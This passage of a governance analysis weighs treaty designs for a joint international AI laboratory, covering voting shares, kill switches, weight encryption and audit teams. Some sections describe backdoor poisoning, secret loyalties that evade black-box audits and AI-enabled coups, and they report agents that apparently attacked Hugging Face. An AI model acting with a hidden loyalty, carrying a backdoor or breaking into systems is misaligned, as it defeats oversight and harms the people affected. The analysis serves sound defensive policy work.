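Deadlock is less safe when the limits need tightening. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft's ban on research into better algorithms should slow this considerably. The head of the technical staff may lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either government could therefore let the halt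 weaken by refusing to approve a lower limit.

Surprise inspections of suspected sites also need consensus, and the article on inspections does not exclude the suspected party from the decision, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues expect each government to rely on its own intelligence as well, and the draft allows any party to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a project that is heading for superintelligence. The council would review such an attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the council could block a finding against itself. The real restraint on each great power would be fear of the other, as Acheson thought it would be under the Baruch Plan.

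The draft protects third states less than the NPT does. The technical staff must pass everything they learn to the United States and China, which decide what to share with the other parties. Other members may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and it can amend the treaty for everyone, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. Leaving offers little relief, because a departing state must surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and remains open to attack if it seems to be building superintelligence.

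Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that a small group can change the rules quickly and that no agreement would work without these two countries. They expect that other powerful states might negotiate seats on it. The two founders would have less to share out unfairly than the owners of a laboratory, since the halt applies to them too and produces no new model. But they could still bend the rules together, for instance by exempting their own military data centres from close monitoring. The draft already permits lighter inspection of sensitive sites, for understandable reasons of secrecy.

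Scher and colleagues say little about a joint laboratory. They reject a joint project as an alternative to the halt, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, but they list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. If the same council ran that project, it would have to make many more decisions, and either member could hold up any of them.

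### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and did not define an incident. China's foreign ministry described the same arrangements but used the term "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

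A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might take it for a deliberate attack. But the channel gives neither government any say over the other's laboratories. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

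The day after the November summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he didn't explain what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). HuffPost Greece reported that he told NBC guardrails were a good thing "at least on a minimal basis" and, when asked what that meant, said he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

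Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The official Chinese news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is compatible with Bessent's but vaguer: Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

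The two countries kept competing while making these promises. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That goal would be hard to reconcile with a laboratory in which both countries had equal access to the best models.

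Opinion in Beijing about the risks of AI may be changing. Four days before Trump's announcement, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs notes that some readers see the article as the journal's view, not a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

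No American or Chinese official appears to have proposed a joint laboratory. The published accounts of the September and November meetings do not mention one. China has invited the United States to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, but that body would not build frontier models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers even an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he applied that to a joint project, Americans could not build the neutral site that the MAGIC proposal suggests.

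## Draft constitutions for a joint AI developer, tested clause by clause

No government has proposed a joint laboratory, but MacAskill's January 2026 draft, which Forethought published as work in progress, includes a plain-English treaty for one. A single organization, owned in shares, would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Its members would need its permission to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. In a version with footnotes, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill adds that he has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to keep AI under control.

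MacAskill names nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but he leaves it out so that China is more likely to join later.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The treaty would reserve 10 per cent for states in good standing, meaning those that have not trained forbidden models or attacked a member. Other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would get none. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he doubts that it would join for less.

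### What the majorities allow

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting its basic aims, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The other members have at most 48 per cent of the votes, so they could not make a major decision without the United States. The United States would need five other founders, and since only four are Five Eyes partners, at least one would have to be a chip country. Any four founders could block a major decision.

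These rules constrain the United States fairly well but do little for states outside the founding group. The nine founders have 67 per cent of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If they all agreed, China could buy the whole 23 per cent, win over every state in good standing and still lose. But if one founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes changed sides, their proposal would fail. Even a small founder's vote could therefore be very valuable, and the aid given to temporary members of the Security Council suggests that other governments would try to buy it.

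### Shares without votes

The calculations change if other states do not buy the 23 per cent. MacAskill does not say whether he means two-thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. It is also unclear whether states in good standing may vote with their 10 per cent, because he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and these states need not be members. The table gives the American share if only voting equity counts.

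| Who votes | Points of equity that vote | American share | Two-thirds without any other state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, states in good standing, and states that bought all 23% | 100 | 52% | No |
| Founders and states that bought all 23% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders and states in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States would need the support of five other founders for a major decision, whatever its share of the votes. However, MacAskill includes this requirement only in his summary of the proposal. The treaty text in the appendix requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision and does not mention the founders again.

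Major decisions under that text include amending the treaty and judging whether a country is in good standing. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. With 67.5 per cent of the votes, the United States could therefore rewrite the treaty or cut off a country without anyone else's consent. Negotiators could easily correct the omission, which is presumably a slip because MacAskill wants the larger majority to limit American power.

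The American share of votes falls to two-thirds when 78 points of equity carry votes. To bring it lower, other states would need to buy just over 1 point if states in good standing can vote, or just over 11 if they cannot. The danger is therefore greatest before the organization has sold much equity, which is also when members would choose a company to build the AI and write rules for its behaviour. American companies could unintentionally prolong this period, because each share they buy leaves one fewer for voting states to buy.

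Counting all 100 points would cause a different problem, because each unsold share would work like a vote against every proposal. The founders would need nearly all their own votes, or help from states in good standing, to make any major decision, so a released model would be hard to withdraw.

The list of major decisions also leaves out the budget, the hiring of senior staff and the start of a training run. It includes deployment, but MacAskill does not define the term, so it might not cover a model used only inside the laboratory. Evidence from existing organizations suggests that a dominant member gains much of its influence through money, staff and the terms of access, and here the United States would control most of these by simple majority.

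Smaller founders might not even attend the discussion. Only countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment have a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent. It could help block a release of the weights, but it would have no seat on the board that chose who guarded them.

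### Intelsat

MacAskill took much of this design from Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's votes depended on its estimated use of the system, based on telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, partly because the estimate counted long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii as well as international calls. The American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent, no matter how many states joined later.

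Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply without Europe.

The United States thus had a larger share in Intelsat than it would have under MacAskill's draft, but the limits on it were firmer. Because the rule required votes from other members, the United States could not meet it alone, however the votes were counted. A treaty for an AI laboratory could copy this rule by requiring, for example, half of all the votes that other states hold. The 60-day rule would be riskier to copy, because objections to a dangerous model could expire.

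A private American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat's satellite system. Congress had created Comsat in 1962, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat was also Intelsat's largest owner and cast the American votes, so it supervised its own work. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed anything. European governments complained that American manufacturers won most of the contracts. Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. Comsat may have consulted them properly, or they may have seen little point in forcing votes they would lose.

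MacAskill's project would likewise hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. All three are American or have American owners. Choosing the company would be a major decision, but decisions about supervising its daily work appear to be ordinary ones. The company's engineers would know far more about the models than the board, and American courts and agencies could give the company orders.

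The other members of Intelsat eventually gained more control. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and Comsat had handed over management by 1979. The United States had expected this. It wanted a quick success in the space race and accepted less influence later in return for more at the beginning.

But the other members also had alternatives. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch a French and German satellite, Symphonie, only if its owners did not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. This strengthened the case for a European rocket, and Europe built Ariane. The permanent agreements also included a procedure for approving separate regional systems. Under a joint AI monopoly, it would be illegal for members to build an alternative of their own.

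MacAskill's treaty copies the promise to renegotiate. Members must make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The American position might be much stronger by then, and Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead is growing. The draft does not provide for failed talks, so the interim shares would presumably stay in force. It would be safer to write the later cap on American votes into the first treaty and have it take effect on a fixed date unless the other members agreed to postpone it.

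### Data centres, switches and keys

Voting rules would not help if the United States took over the data centres after they had produced AGI. MacAskill proposes three physical safeguards against this. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders would have access to shut-off switches, and nobody could decrypt the model weights without the consent of six founders.

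The clause on location puts half of the computing power in the United States and the rest in "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so a literal reading would allow it to host all of the computing power.

Even with the clause corrected, the United States could seize half of the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so losing the other half would set the United States back about seven and a half months. It could make up some of the loss by taking chips from its own cloud companies. The other hosts could seize their share too, and every additional site gives spies another target. Still, a delay of some months might give the other founders time to respond.

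A shut-off switch is a stronger threat, because one founder could stop the American sites as well as its own. It is also easier to misuse. A founder could threaten to stop the laboratory to get better access to the models, or could stop it by mistake. If each of the nine founders had a 2 per cent chance per year of using its switch wrongly, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut this to about 1 per cent at most, and two of the eight founders other than the United States could probably agree quickly if American troops had entered the building.

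The switches also conflict with good security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that the data centres have no connection to outside networks, which would rule out a remote switch. Each founder would then need its own staff at every site, as the four powers had at Spandau, and the host could remove those staff. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive a new code would be harder for the host to override, because it would have to bypass the controls in the chips themselves.

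MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Because destruction is permanent, a founder would be less likely to threaten it over a minor quarrel. But the chips that the United States owned would keep running even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

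For the weights, MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a number among several holders. The laboratory would encrypt the weights and split the key. It would hide the key, s, in a curve whose other coefficients are random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, and the key is its value at x = 0.

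A version that needs only two holders uses a straight line, with the key as its value at zero. If the holders' points are (1, 10) and (2, 13), the line rises by 3 at each step, so the key is 7. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could have any value at zero. In the same way, when six points are needed, any five founders, such as the Five Eyes countries, could pool theirs and still know nothing about the key, if the laboratory uses a suitable kind of arithmetic.

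This would protect a stored model very well, though any four founders could keep it locked indefinitely, and if four lost their points, it could never be unlocked. But to run the model, the laboratory would need six founders to release the key, and the chips on American soil would then hold decrypted weights.

Some chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but the host has physical access to the machines and plenty of time to attack them. In 2025 American university researchers extracted secret keys from protected processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to a computer's memory. The laboratory could instead divide the model so that each continent held only half of its layers. Each word or word fragment the model produced would then require a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes roughly 70 milliseconds. Users might tolerate that delay, but it would make training far more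 cumbersome. A thief with half of the layers would also find it easier to rebuild the rest.

Once a government has a complete copy of the model, the split key is useless, and the switches cannot stop chips outside the laboratory. The location of the data centres would still matter somewhat, because a stolen model needs chips and a government with fewer chips can run fewer copies. These safeguards would work better against an open takeover, which the other founders would notice, than against a quiet theft.

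### Secret loyalties

The laboratory's leaders would have less need to steal the weights, because they could change what the model does. MacAskill's draft treaty allows members to put constraints on the AI's constitution, the document that describes how it should behave, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person. But these constraints control only the aims that the developers write down, and the draft does not create a body to check whether the finished model has other aims.

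Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a secret loyalty from a backdoor, a simpler kind of tampering. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger and works out for itself how to advance its master's interests in each new situation. If such a model helped to run a joint laboratory, it might give its master's country slightly better advice or overlook a security warning about him.

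Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but the number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, so an insider might not have to alter a noticeable share of the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne thought that existing models weren't intelligent enough, or aware enough of their situation, to scheme on someone's behalf, but that they might soon be. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had no known secret loyalty, but agents that can coordinate an attack over several days have at least some of the abilities needed for such scheming.

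*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader who wants to seize control has always needed help from many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, officers of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the leader needs far fewer people. The paper also warns that an AI loyal to the leader could pass that loyalty on to successors it helps build.

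The same applies to people who might report a crime. If a plot needs n people and each independently reports it with probability r, the chance that nobody does is:

P = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person's chance of exposing the plot, r, is 5 per cent, a plot of fifty people stays secret about 8 per cent of the time and a plot of five about 77 per cent. Real people do not decide independently, and they can stay silent for a long time, as the staff who altered the *Doing Business* rankings did. But much of what the public knows about misconduct in international organizations came from their employees, or from people like Katharine Gun in the governments involved.

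AI workers could also make a coup harder. Developers could train them to refuse and report illegal orders, and threats to immigration status or income would not work on them. But this protection depends on who controls the training. A director who could secretly retrain the models could remove the refusals from all of them at once, whereas she would have to persuade or replace human staff one by one.

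### Separate teams for audit and risk

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes two internal teams to check a laboratory. An audit team would see whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step, such as training a model, using it internally or giving it access to more systems. A board of technical experts above both teams would have to approve each step by a supermajority.

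Hastings-Woodhouse separates the estimate of risk from the decision about what to do because people who want to proceed tend to find the risk acceptable. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council recommended keeping the two tasks distinct but did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might communicate badly. She thinks the stakes of AGI justify separate staff anyway and suggests weekly meetings to help them communicate.

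Several provisions would make it harder for a director to hide problems. Technical staff would send reports of dangerous abilities to the auditors and the risk monitors as well as to the leadership, so the director could not filter them first. Any technical employee could halt a training run briefly, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people. An employee with a safety concern could remain anonymous by having a representative argue the case before a panel. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the right to halt, but an hour's delay is a small loss if the concern is genuine.

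The proposal is weaker against capture. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote it for a project under the US government and left the concentration of power outside its scope. The two teams would look for loss of control and dangerous misuse, but neither is assigned to check whom a model serves. She also suggests that, with the board's agreement, the risk monitors might use the laboratory's own models to help with forecasts. A model with a secret loyalty could then help estimate the danger it posed. The monitors would do better to use an older model they had examined independently, even if it made worse forecasts.

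The choice of auditors would be another weakness. One of her options is a special inspector general, an official who investigates a particular American government programme. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Bustani also won his case without getting his job back. As with a separate certifier, the members that do not run the joint laboratory could choose its auditors. The auditors should report before the board commits itself.

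Finding a secret loyalty would require more than questioning the finished model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) indicates that auditors who can only question the model may miss loyalties that appear in narrow circumstances. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend securing the computers used for training, recording where the training data came from, examining the weights and monitoring the model in use. They consider all of these defences underdeveloped. Training records may be the most promising at present, because a director can hide a loyalty in a model's billions of weights more easily than explain an unrecorded training run.

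### What outside evaluators got to see in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match this. Because these pledges are voluntary, the companies could still restrict what the evaluators see or end the arrangement.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack better shows what access can look like in practice. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings on the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July. They stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

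A joint laboratory could copy that last practice. Governments will often insist that some findings stay secret, and the other members cannot see what an auditor has left out. Those members can at least ask the auditor to mark any conclusions that the omitted findings would change, and to certify that they would not change the others.

The investigation was also limited because it was short, took place after the attack, and needed the agreement of the company under investigation. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it had still not disclosed some matters.

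According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry should let investigators run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without parts of its training data to see how it changes. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would want much the same access. Retraining a large model is expensive, so the treaty would have to reserve computing power for it, or the director could refuse because of the cost.

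Such access would also make the auditors a security risk. The six days at OpenAI suggest that a company will trust a few carefully chosen outsiders with sensitive material, but those outsiders did not answer to rival states. The laboratory could have auditors from different countries work in pairs on its own machines and allow them to take away only their conclusions.

The monopoly would also weaken the auditors' position. If OpenAI stopped cooperating with METR, METR could still work with OpenAI's competitors and publish a comparison that embarrassed OpenAI. A joint laboratory would have no competitors, and a firm that specialized in testing frontier models would have only one client. The treaty would therefore have to set the firm's right to enter the laboratory, its budget and the length of its contract, so that neither the director nor a simple majority of the votes could change them.

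## Formal models: is influence for the strongest member the price of a workable monopoly?

MacAskill's case for an American majority reflects a general argument about any joint AI monopoly:

1. A monopoly on advanced AI cannot work unless the leading AI state belongs to it.
2. That state will join, and stay, only if it expects to do better inside than outside.
3. It will demand control in return.
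4. The other members must therefore accept some capture or give up the monopoly.

The last step goes slightly too far, because a majority that the treaty openly grants is not in itself capture. But a strong state may also want to bend the rules it agreed to, and political scientists have tried to explain when the other members tolerate that.

### Stone's unwritten bargain

The strongest states often settle for fewer votes than their power would suggest. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013) explains this by distinguishing three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the director before a proposal reaches the board. Structural power comes from a good outside option that would hurt the other members if the state used it.

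In ordinary times, the organization follows its rules, and weaker members have more say than their power would otherwise give them. When the strongest state cares intensely about a decision, the others let it take control for a while, because a state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests. Weaker states have less to gain from breaking their promises, so the others can believe them.

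This bargain works only if overriding the rules does the strongest state moderate harm, usually through bad publicity. If the harm is too small, the strongest state overrides the rules routinely and the weaker members would be better off leaving. If it is too great, the strongest state loses interest in the organization. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* gives an example of each failure. The IMF favored American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. When the UN Security Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States bypassed it.

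The design of an organization affects how hard it is to interfere with its decisions. Interfering with a court is hard because judges must give legal reasons for their decisions. Interfering is easier when a director has wide discretion and the members cannot see how she reaches her decisions. A joint AI laboratory would probably give its director such discretion, and it would have good security reasons for secrecy.

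The bargain also assumes that the leading state will give back any control it takes in an emergency. The IMF can make an exceptional loan to a country the United States cares about and then return to its usual rules. In an AI laboratory, the leading state would care most about decisions that matter just as much to the other members, such as whether to halt a powerful new model. A week of control might also be long enough to copy the weights. Giving the other members extra votes on ordinary business would do little to make up for that.

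### Lipscy on organizations without competitors

Phillip Lipscy, another political scientist, argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that how quickly organizations redistribute influence when the balance of power among their members changes depends on competition. If a dissatisfied member can get the same service elsewhere or found a rival organization, the others have to offer it more influence or risk its departure. They have little reason to do so when rivals cannot easily enter the field, so the original distribution of influence lasts much longer.

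The World Bank and the IMF make a useful comparison because they have similar members and voting rules. Development lending has many suppliers, including regional banks and national aid agencies, while few bodies can rescue a country in a financial crisis. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in the 1980s but not the IMF's until the 1990s. Lipscy also discusses ICANN, which manages the internet's naming system. A rival system would split the internet, so dissatisfied governments had no good alternative, and the United States kept its special supervisory role until 2016.

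A joint AI monopoly would be an extreme case because competition would be illegal. Lipscy's theory therefore implies that its founding shares would be very hard to change, even if they no longer matched the members' power or population. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to fix the shares anyway. After AGI, a country might multiply its population quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and take over any system that gave each person a vote. It concedes that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

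The leading AI state would be the exception, since it could still demand new terms by threatening to revive a national programme.

### A model with a secretariat

Malis and colleagues add the organization's staff to the bargain. In their model of a development lender, everyone knows what each project is worth politically to the leading state, but nobody knows its developmental value exactly. The game then has three steps:

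1. The secretariat studies the project and decides whether to recommend it.
2. If it does, it gives the members everything it has learned.
3. The leading state and the other members decide whether to support the project, which needs half of the weighted votes.

In the main version, the leading state cares only about politics and its share of the cost. The other members care about development, their costs and some private interests of their own. The secretariat cares about neither development nor politics and simply wants the board to approve projects. Preparing a proposal costs it c, approval brings it ψ, and a rejection damages its reputation by ρ. It therefore recommends a project only if:

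chance of approval ≥ (c + ρ) / (ψ + ρ)

With a cost of 1, reputational damage of 2 and a gain of 4, the secretariat needs at least a 50 per cent chance of approval. That chance depends on how many of the other members have to agree. If the leading state holds a share α of the votes, a project it supports must win over a fraction (1 − 2α) / (2 − 2α) of the other members, and a project it opposes must win over 1 / (2 − 2α) of them.

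| Leading state's share of the votes | Support needed from the others if it agrees | Support needed from the others if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 16% (about the American share at the World Bank) | 40% | 60% |
| 33% | 25% | 75% |
| 45% | 9% | 91% |

The secretariat therefore sets a lower standard for projects that the leading state likes, without being told to. The lender usually decides by consensus, but voting shares still matter because the chair judges consensus partly by adding up the votes behind each side.

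The other members can gain by giving the leading state more votes. When the secretariat cannot judge projects well, it holds back many reasonable proposals for fear of rejection. If the leading state has a large block of votes, the secretariat can be more confident that the projects this state likes will pass, so it proposes more of them, including some good ones.

This stops working as the leading state's share approaches one half. That state's opinion then decides everything, and the secretariat no longer has to look for projects with developmental value. Malis and colleagues assume that the average project is not worth the members' money, so prospective members refuse to join. Harry Dexter White, who negotiated the creation of the IMF for the United States, similarly doubted that many countries would join if one or two powers could control the fund's policies.

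Malis and colleagues suggest that, under conditions like those after the Second World War, the leading state might hold 33 per cent of the votes and bear 90 per cent of the costs. These figures come from numbers chosen to illustrate the model and are not estimates.

### Why expertise can drive the leading state out

If the secretariat's reports are poor, the other members rely more on their own impressions and disagree, so the leading state's votes can decide the result. If the reports are nearly perfect, almost all the other members support a good project and oppose a bad one. A leading state with less than half of the votes cannot change either result, so the secretariat no longer gains anything by favouring it.

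Some improvement in expertise helps the leading state too, because a more confident secretariat recommends more projects of every kind. Beyond a certain point, further improvement hurts it. With a perfectly informed secretariat, its average gain from each approved project is:

η(2τ − 1) − κ

Here τ is the share of projects the leading state likes, η is how strongly it cares about them, and κ is its share of the cost. If it likes half of the projects, its political gains and losses cancel out, and it leaves because it would still have to pay its share of the cost. If it likes 80 per cent of them and η is 5, it gains 3 before costs, and it may well stay because κ cannot exceed 1. An expert secretariat is therefore most likely to drive out a leading state that often disagrees with the other members.

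Malis and colleagues think this may help explain recent American withdrawals from international organizations, but they do not test it against other explanations. When President Trump gave his reasons for leaving the WHO, for example, he did not say that its staff had become too expert.

### From development loans to AI models

Part of the model would apply to an AI laboratory. Its board would depend on the staff's technical judgement. Researchers who wanted to build new AI systems would have much the same reason to please a large voter as a secretariat that wants projects approved.

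The reason for giving that voter more votes does not apply well to an AI monopoly. A cautious development lender misses some good loans, and the worst result of a bad loan in the model is a poor return. Project values in the model follow a bell curve, so disasters are extremely rare. A cautious AI monopoly exists because one bad decision could be disastrous, so its members might want a secretariat that holds back doubtful proposals. Extra votes for the leading state would make the staff less careful with the AI models that the state most wanted.

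The result about expertise also depends on the other members having only small private interests. When those interests are large, members who agree on the facts still disagree about what to do, so the leading state's votes remain useful. For a leading state with 33 per cent of the votes, a formula from Malis and colleagues implies that even a perfectly informed secretariat sets a lower standard for projects that state likes. The gap is about 1.3 times the typical spread of the members' private interests.

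Those interests would be large in an AI laboratory, since every government would want to know what a new model could do for its army and its companies. Expertise would therefore probably weaken the leading state less than it would in a development bank. That would make the leading state less likely to leave, but it would also make the staff less independent of that state.

The leading state would also care about some of the same risks as everyone else. In an appendix, Malis and colleagues let the leading state value development as well as politics. It is then guaranteed to reject a perfectly expert secretariat only if it cares little enough about development. The United States would presumably want to know whether an AI model could escape human control, because Americans would be among the victims. It therefore has a reason to want competent safety staff, and the formal model is a poor argument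 for keeping them ignorant.

The model also assumes that the secretariat is honest. Malis and colleagues justify this assumption for the World Bank by pointing to its long public project documents and later evaluations. A joint AI laboratory would have to keep many of its test results secret, and a director could withhold some from the board. The model can explain why staff favour a strong member, but it leaves out the possibility that leaders deceive all the members.

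Finally, the other members might accept a much larger American share than the model allows. Malis and colleagues assume that members can refuse to join a development lender and spend their money on development themselves. If a country that refuses to join an AI monopoly gets no advanced AI, it may accept almost any terms. In both this model and Stone's theory, the weaker members' ability to do without the organization limits what the leading state can take. A ban on other laboratories would weaken that limit.

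### Whether the leading state can do without the others

For a full monopoly, the first premise is hard to dispute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. A ban without the United States would leave out most of that computing power.

But the United States also needs other countries, which limits how much it can demand. Forethought points out that governments could threaten a country close to AGI with war, or with the loss of essential chipmaking supplies, to get a copy of the model weights. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could make the supply threat more credibly than most countries. By worsening the United States' outside option, they could get it to join on terms less generous to it.

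Their leverage has limits. Chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, so the threat would work best early, before the United States had built up a large stock. Several of these countries also rely on the United States for their defence, and a supplier that kept selling while the others stopped would win their business. Forethought also notes that a project that included the whole supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain. Suppliers that joined without keeping some control over future deliveries would therefore give up part of their leverage.

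The American outside option may also be worse than it looks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start with the assumption that makes a race attractive, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might attack before the system was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overwhelm a democracy's checks and balances.

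Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, winning a race alone at 3, a race by both sides at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so it prefers to hold back when p is above 50 per cent.

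In that situation, good evidence that China was holding back could give the United States a reason to join even without special control. But these values depend on what its leaders believe. A president who thought American engineers could keep the system under control might value winning far more than mutual restraint. He also might not count the concentration of power at home as a loss, since he would gain that power.

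### Benefits instead of control

The third premise leaves out benefits other than control that the other members could offer the leading state, such as a larger share of the profits, guaranteed access to the models, or money for data centres. Suppose the United States values its outside option at 100 and ordinary membership at 80. It would join if offered control worth 20, but also if offered control worth 5 and other benefits worth 15.

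The United States has accepted less than full control elsewhere. According to Malis and colleagues, the State Department reported in 1978 that international lenders had voted on more than 500 loans since the start of 1977. The United States had opposed ten and abstained on seventeen, and all twenty-seven went ahead. Between 1992 and 1996, it voted more than 100 times against development bank loans on environmental grounds. The boards approved nearly all of those loans, and the United States remained a member throughout.

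Another possible explanation, from Stone's theory, is that the United States tolerated these defeats because it could still prevail on the few decisions it cared about most. If so, the votes show that it can do without day-to-day control, but not that it would give up control in a crisis. An AI laboratory might make more decisions this important to the United States than a development bank does.

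Without a majority, the leading state would also have to trust the other members to keep providing its benefits. A veto over changes to its agreed share of profits and access would address much of this concern without letting it run the laboratory. The leading state could reasonably demand some protection, but that protection need not be a majority.

### When the outside option grows

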